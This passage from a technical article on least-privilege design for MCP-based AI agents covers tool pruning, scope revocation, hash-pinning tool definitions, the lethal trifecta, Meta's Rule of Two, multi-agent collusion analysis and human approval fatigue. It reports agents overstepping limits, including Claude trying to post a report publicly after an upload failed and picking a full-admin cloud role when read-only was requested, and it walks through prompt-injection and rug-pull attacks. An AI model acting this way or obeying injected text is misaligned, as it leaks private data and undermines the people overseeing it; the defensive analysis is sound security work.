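If a tool is needed once a year on average, the log would have to cover three years to have a 95% chance of containing a call. Few developers will wait that long, so the first step has to include asking the people who depend on the agent. For a scheduled job, the log only has to cover the date it runs. If the agent uses tool search, the log should also include searches, because the model may need a tool that it looked for and didn't find.

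The fourth step is the one that reduces permissions, and it is easy to skip because everything still works without it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features but keep them all when those features are retired. One scope may serve several tools, so the developer has to compare the granted scopes with the needs of every remaining tool. If G is the set of granted scopes, K the set of tools to keep and s(t) the scopes that tool t needs, the developer can revoke

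G \ ⋃ s(t), for all t in K.

Suppose the accounts agent loses a newsletter tool that needed `contacts:read` and `mail:send`. The late-payment emails still need `mail:send`, so only `contacts:read` can go.

Revoking a scope once may not be enough, because under MCP's union rule the client's next step-up request would include `contacts:read` again. The developer should therefore also clear the stored set of scopes and cancel any refresh token. A server that uses a static key may have no scopes to remove. If so, the developer has to create a narrower key and cancel the old one.

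The test in the fifth step should record which tools the agent uses as well as whether it finishes the job. Yang and colleagues found that models often turned to more powerful tools after ordinary ones failed. An agent that loses a tool for correcting one invoice might instead use a tool that edits the whole ledger, and the job would still appear to succeed.

### When frequency of use misleads

Pruning tools only by how often the agent calls them can remove useful tools and keep dangerous ones, because a log doesn't show whether the agent needed a call or what the call could have damaged. A tool for restoring backups would be removed if it went unused for two years, even though the company might later need it to recover its records. A tool that runs any shell command would be kept, since it may appear in the log every day because it can do almost anything, including jobs for which a safer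 tool exists.

Usage and potential harm therefore need separate judgements:

| Use | Little harm if misused | Serious harm if misused |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Keep it loaded | Replace it with narrower tools, or require approval |
| Rare but needed | Load it on demand | Disable it and grant access for each job |
| None, and no job needs it | Remove it | Remove it first, with its credentials |

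The backup tool belongs in the second row. The agent doesn't need standing permission to restore a backup, but a person must be able to grant that permission quickly, and someone should practise doing so before an emergency. If the log shows that nearly all the shell tool's calls compress files or check free disk space, the developer can replace the tool with two narrow ones.

### Pruning prompt templates

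A log of tool calls doesn't show which prompt templates are used, because users select templates and the client fetches their text with a separate `prompts/get` request. The server or a gateway can record those requests. But some users may have copied a template's text into their own notes, so a template with no recorded requests may still be in use.

Unused prompt templates take up few tokens or none, because a host can show a menu of 40 without putting any of them in the model's context. The risk is that a user selects one that contains a hostile instruction. The template's text usually enters the conversation as the user's own message, which gives the instruction more weight than the same words would have in a tool result. A user who picks "Plan a vacation" from a menu may never see the full text.

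Templates and tools also depend on each other. If the developer removes `searchHotels` while a travel template still includes an instruction to use it, the model may fail or pick a substitute. Before disabling a tool, the developer should search the templates for its name. If people still use a template that refers to the tool, the tool may be worth keeping even if it is rarely called. When two servers offer similar templates, the company should keep the one whose text it has reviewed and tell users which one it has withdrawn.

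### How an inventory goes out of date

An inventory describes the servers as they were on the day someone made it. *Exposed by Design* reports that a scan in July 2026 confirmed 464 public MCP servers, and 193 of them (41.6%) were missing from the next scan three days later. Servers that a company pays for are probably more stable, and some of the missing ones may only have been offline. Still, an agent can keep a credential for a server that no longer exists. If the server's web address later passes to someone else, the agent might send that credential to the new owner.

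A server that stays installed can also change its tool definitions. Suppose a company approves a weather tool in March after reading its description. In June, the server's author adds an instruction for the model to include the user's recent files in every request. Security researchers often call this a rug pull. The tool's name is still `get_weather`, so a host that records approvals only by name will accept the new description.

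MCP has two features that help clients keep their lists of tools, prompts and resources current. In the July 2026 revision, a client can open a `subscriptions/listen` stream and ask to be notified when these lists change. MCP also requires each list to carry a `ttlMs` value, the suggested number of milliseconds for which the client may treat its copy as fresh. If the value is 3,600,000, the model may see tools for up to an hour after the server has withdrawn them. If the server marks its list `public` in `cacheScope`, a shared gateway may keep serving the old copy to many users.

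Both features help prevent confusion when servers are honest, but neither protects against a hostile server, which can change a description without sending a notice. The protocol also no longer redelivers messages after a stream breaks, so a client that reconnects should fetch the lists again in case it missed a change.

To detect every change, the host can pin each definition with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text does:

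```text
fingerprint = SHA-256(name, description, input schema,
                      output schema, annotations)
```

The host stores the fingerprint when someone approves the tool, and calculates it again whenever it fetches the list. If the two differ, the host withholds the tool until a person has compared the versions. The host should put the fields in a fixed order before each calculation, so that a harmless rearrangement doesn't change the fingerprint. Browsers offer a similar protection, Subresource Integrity, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as a check that a third-party script hasn't changed since the developer approved it.

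For security, a changed tool definition has to wait for approval after it is detected. *MCP Tool Search by Default* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, describes ScaleMCP, a research system that uses SHA-256 hashes to detect changed definitions and update its search index automatically. This keeps the index accurate, but it would also promptly load the altered weather tool.

A hash of a tool's definition doesn't cover the code behind it. A remote server's operator can start copying the data in each call without changing the description. For a local server, the developer can also pin the package version. Prompt templates need a separate fingerprint, because the prompt list gives only each template's name, description and arguments, while the text comes from `prompts/get`. The host can request each template with fixed sample arguments and hash the result.

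### How MCP prunes its own features

Protocols accumulate unused parts too. The July 2026 revision deprecated Roots, Sampling and Logging much as a careful developer would retire a tool. A public registry lists them, and the specification names a replacement for each. The maintainers also adopted a policy under which features move from active to deprecated to removed, and must stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal. These three could therefore be removed in July 2027 at the earliest.

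The process can take much longer. MCP deprecated HTTP+SSE, an older method of sending messages over HTTP, in its March 2025 revision, but it was still in the specification 16 months later.

Replacements need their own security review. A server should now call a model provider directly instead of using Sampling, so the server's author pays for the model and the server no longer sends prompts through the user's model. Suggested replacements for Roots include a tool argument and a setting in the server's configuration. If the folder is a tool argument, the model chooses it on every call, and injected text can influence that choice. A folder set in the configuration stays the same until someone edits it. This is the better choice for a workflow that always uses the same folder, if the operating system also keeps the server out of other folders.

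## What can an agent with narrow permissions still do wrong?

A clinic's reception agent might read patients' email, look up their records and send replies, with one tool for each job. It needs all three tools, so its over-privilege ratio is zero and applying least privilege would remove none of them. A stranger can still email the clinic an injected instruction to send him a patient's test results. The agent may then read the message, open the record and mail it to him, using only the permissions its job requires.

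### Three permissions that are unsafe together

Simon Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily trick an agent into handing over private data if the agent has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The third element is easy to overlook, because even an agent without an email tool can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text.

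MCP makes the combination more likely because users connect servers from different sources. The clinic might get its inbox tool from one company and its records tool from another, and neither company would know about the other's tool. Willison notes that when researchers found such flaws in finished products, the makers usually fixed them by closing the outgoing channel. No vendor can do that for tools that a user has combined.

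Filters that look for injected instructions are a weak substitute. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, repeatedly adjusting their attacks to get past them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

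Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The clinic's agent has all three, and each way of removing one has a drawback.

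| Property removed | Change to the clinic's agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads messages only from staff | It can't answer patients |
| B | It has no access to records | It can answer only general questions |
| C | It drafts replies and a person sends them | Staff must read every draft |

Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. For example, it could search the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening private files.

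The trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an injected instruction to cancel every appointment, which needs no private data and no outgoing message. The Rule of Two covers more because it includes changes of state, but Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state (C) can do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to sensitive systems or private data (B) includes every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could change things only somewhere like an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

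Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection but makes the rule much stricter. If the clinic's appointment book counts as a sensitive system, an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits the book has all three properties, even if it can't open any records. Many useful agents that read outside text would then need a person to approve their changes.

An agent can also do harm with only two of the properties. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal company drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Nothing in the account suggests an attacker, so B and C would have been enough for a leak. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

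An agent that saves notes for later can also get round the rule, because the rule applies only to a single session. An injected instruction could enter the notes in a session without private data and take effect in a later session that has it. The case studies by Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory.

### Combinations spread across several agents

Suppose the clinic splits the job between two agents. An intake agent reads email and writes tickets, and a records agent reads the tickets, opens records and sends replies. The intake agent, which reads strangers' email, can no longer open a record. But it may copy the injected instruction into a ticket, and the records agent may follow it. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately could easily approve both.

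Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a method for finding such combinations before the agents run. It starts with a tree of the organisation's resources, in which the root has depth 0, divisions have depth 1, and so on. The structural distance between two different resources u and v is

ultra(u, v) = 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both. Resources in different top-level divisions are 1/2 apart, and the distance falls by a factor of four with each further level they share. A resource has a distance of zero from itself.

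Each resource also has a multiplier F between 1 and 2, based on labels for confidentiality, integrity and control of access that accumulate along the path from the root. The "blast radius" between an action a on resource u and an action b on resource v is

d(a, b) = max{F(u), F(v)} × ultra(u, v).

Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. If agent U writes to something that agent V reads, U's influence potential Φ(U → V) is the largest blast radius between anything U can write and anything V can read. If they communicate directly, the calculation uses all of both agents' actions. The method draws an arrow from U to V if they meet and Φ(U → V) is at least θ, a threshold the organisation chooses.

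An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that the agents it can reach by following arrows can do:

E(U) = ⋃ A(V), for U itself and every V reachable from U,

where A(V) is the set of actions assigned to V. With an arrow between the clinic's two agents, the intake agent's effective autonomy includes opening records and sending mail. Parisel treats this as a worst case, since an arrow doesn't prove that one agent can make another do anything.

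The method then flags a pair of agents for "collusion", which need not be deliberate, in any of these cases:

- U can approve V's access to something, and U can influence V.
- U can approve V's access to something, and V can influence U's decision.
- U can influence V, and their effective autonomy spans two areas that company policy keeps separate.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it has no flagged pairs, someone has authorised every arrow, and no two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a second limit, τ.

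Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company with ten agents. One agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a second reads it and decides whether the first may open a restricted release. Both agents are within the limit for a single agent (τ = 0.5), so checking each one alone finds no problem. The method flags the pair because the first agent can influence a decision about its own access.

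That warning depends on a permission that the deciding agent doesn't need for its decision. The agent can also read a deployment policy in the engineering division, which is at a distance of 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 from a finance report that the first agent can write. If an administrator removed this unnecessary permission, the largest remaining distance would be 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. The arrow and the warning would disappear, although the first agent could still supply misleading evidence. Lowering θ would restore the warning but could flag many more pairs.

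The example shows that the definitions can be calculated and that they separate the six cases Parisel built to illustrate them. He didn't apply the method to a real company's permissions, or measure how many dangerous combinations it misses or how many harmless ones it flags. Each organisation has to set its own θ and τ, and Parisel leaves evaluating how well those settings perform to future work. The method also ignores the order of events, and it treats the distance between reading a file and deleting it as zero because both actions concern the same resource.

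The calculation takes little computing power. For 100 agents with 50 actions each, it compares at most about 25 million pairs of actions. Describing every resource, label and approval correctly, and keeping the description current, takes far more work. A company that can't do this could still list which agents write to places that others read, and add up what each connected group can do. That would be enough to reveal the clinic's problem.

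### Delegating more than the subtask needs

The rule from the fifth section, that a subagent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's, allows the subset to be the whole set. Suppose the clinic's records agent asks a helper to translate one letter into Polish. The helper needs the text of the letter and no tools. If the host passes on the parent's token, the helper can open every patient's record without breaking the rule. If N is the set of permissions that the subtask needs, the stricter condition is

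P(helper) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ N.

It is as hard to work out which permissions a subtask needs as it is for a user's request. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic check detected the mismatch. Without it, whoever received that access could have changed anything in the account.

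A helper with narrow permissions can still influence a parent with broad ones. If the Polish letter contains an injected instruction, the helper might include it in the translation. The parent, which can open records and send mail, would then read it. Parisel treats every communication link as two-way for this reason. The clinic should therefore restrict what the helper can do and treat its answer as untrusted text.

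### A permitted action with the wrong details

Suppose an accounts agent is allowed to pay invoices of up to $5,000. It receives an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and pays a genuine invoice into the account named in the email. The agent needed the payment tool, its token covered payments, and the amount was within the limit. The only problem was that the agent took the account number from the email.

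The company could stop this payment with a fixed list of approved accounts. The clinic's problem is harder because its agent has to write to any patient and include information from that patient's record. A suitable rule would let text derived from a record go only to the address in that record. No list of tools or addresses can express this rule, because the permitted address depends on which record the text came from, so the software has to track the text's source.

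Surapani and colleagues describe the decision using two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and the other of where content came from and where it can go. A check on a tool call should use both to determine whether the agent has the authority and whether the content that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority. A check that uses only the first graph cannot distinguish a patient's request for her own results from a stranger's request for them.

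Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, make this kind of tracking possible by having the agent write a program for the task before running it. Ordinary program analysis can then trace how data would move through the program, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. This requires tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this text to this address". An agent that works by clicking on a screen doesn't provide enough information for the analysis.

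Case studies of 11 attacks suggest that tracking data matters at least as much as narrowing permissions. Most of the attacks involved insecure flows of information, while fewer than half violated least privilege. These are selected examples, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

Tracking can't detect an error in a trusted source. If a clerk types the wrong account number into the supplier register, a payment to that account still satisfies the rule. Tracking also becomes less precise once a model has read several records, because its summary may draw on any of them. A cautious system would then have to block many harmless replies or ask a person about them.

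### How well do people review an agent's requests?

Several of these remedies end with a person approving the action. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews each call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

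Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, and people may check commands more carefully when their own projects could be damaged. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit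 or fatigue rather than growing trust.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote permission rules in advance, but this didn't stop agents from overreaching. Of the 140 rules, 114 deferred the decision until the agent made its request. The agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and users had approved 133 of them. A flat ban on access to private data would have blocked all overreach involving that data without blocking any required action.

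A better approach is to ask a person about fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The clinic's agent could then look up opening hours without asking, but would need approval to send a record to a new address.

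Suppose the sorting step sends a share q of dangerous actions to a person, who refuses a share h of those. Together they stop a share q × h. In Anthropic's test, h was about 17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts. If fewer prompts kept h at 17%, sorting would stop more dangerous actions than asking about everything, as long as q exceeded about 29% (5/17). But even with perfect sorting, the person would approve about 83% of the dangerous actions. Software should therefore block actions that are never acceptable, and ask a person only when the answer depends on something the software can't judge.

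People may also do better with larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they examined the plans. A request to approve a single call can also leave out the context that makes the call risky. An email attachment may look harmless unless the prompt mentions that the agent opened a confidential record two steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an interface that links a requested action to the earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

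Refusing one call may not be enough, because the agent can look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users specify whether they are forbidding the agent to read a password file or forbidding any approach that needs the password.

Replacing the person with a classifier avoids fatigue, but the classifier sometimes fails. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks had been tuned against an older model, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who could adapt to the classifier would do better. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, the improved classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

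### Should a gateway or each service make the checks?

A company can check its agents' calls in a central gateway or at each service that receives them. The best argument for a gateway is that it can check calls to different services together. The clinic's inbox, record system and mail service each receive one ordinary request. Only software with access to all three requests can enforce a rule that the agent needs approval to send mail after it has read a stranger's message and opened a record. A gateway can also restrict calls to a service whose credentials are too broad and whose developer won't narrow them.

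The best argument for checks at the service is that they cover every request, including one from someone who has stolen a token and bypassed the gateway. The service also has information that the gateway lacks. If an agent requests record 5127, the record system can look up whose record it is and whether the user lost access to it this morning, while the gateway may have only the number. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules become brittle when software enforces them at a level where the meaning of an action isn't visible.

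A gateway that uses one powerful credential for all its agents can weaken the service's checks, because the service can't identify the user behind each request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, so security teams must also verify whom an agent is acting for.

The two arguments concern different failures, so a company with sensitive data needs both kinds of check. The service should enforce what each user and agent may do with each record, because that check is the hardest to bypass. The gateway should enforce rules about combinations, and the services should refuse agents' requests that don't come through it. Neither the service nor the gateway can reliably determine which text led the model to make a call, so the host has to track that.

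An intermediary can also use information from the service. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that confines browser agents. It applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to a website, because a message such as "post this comment on issue 745" has a clearer meaning than the clicks that produced it. ceLLMate interprets these messages using information from the website's developers, so its rules can be only as precise as that information.
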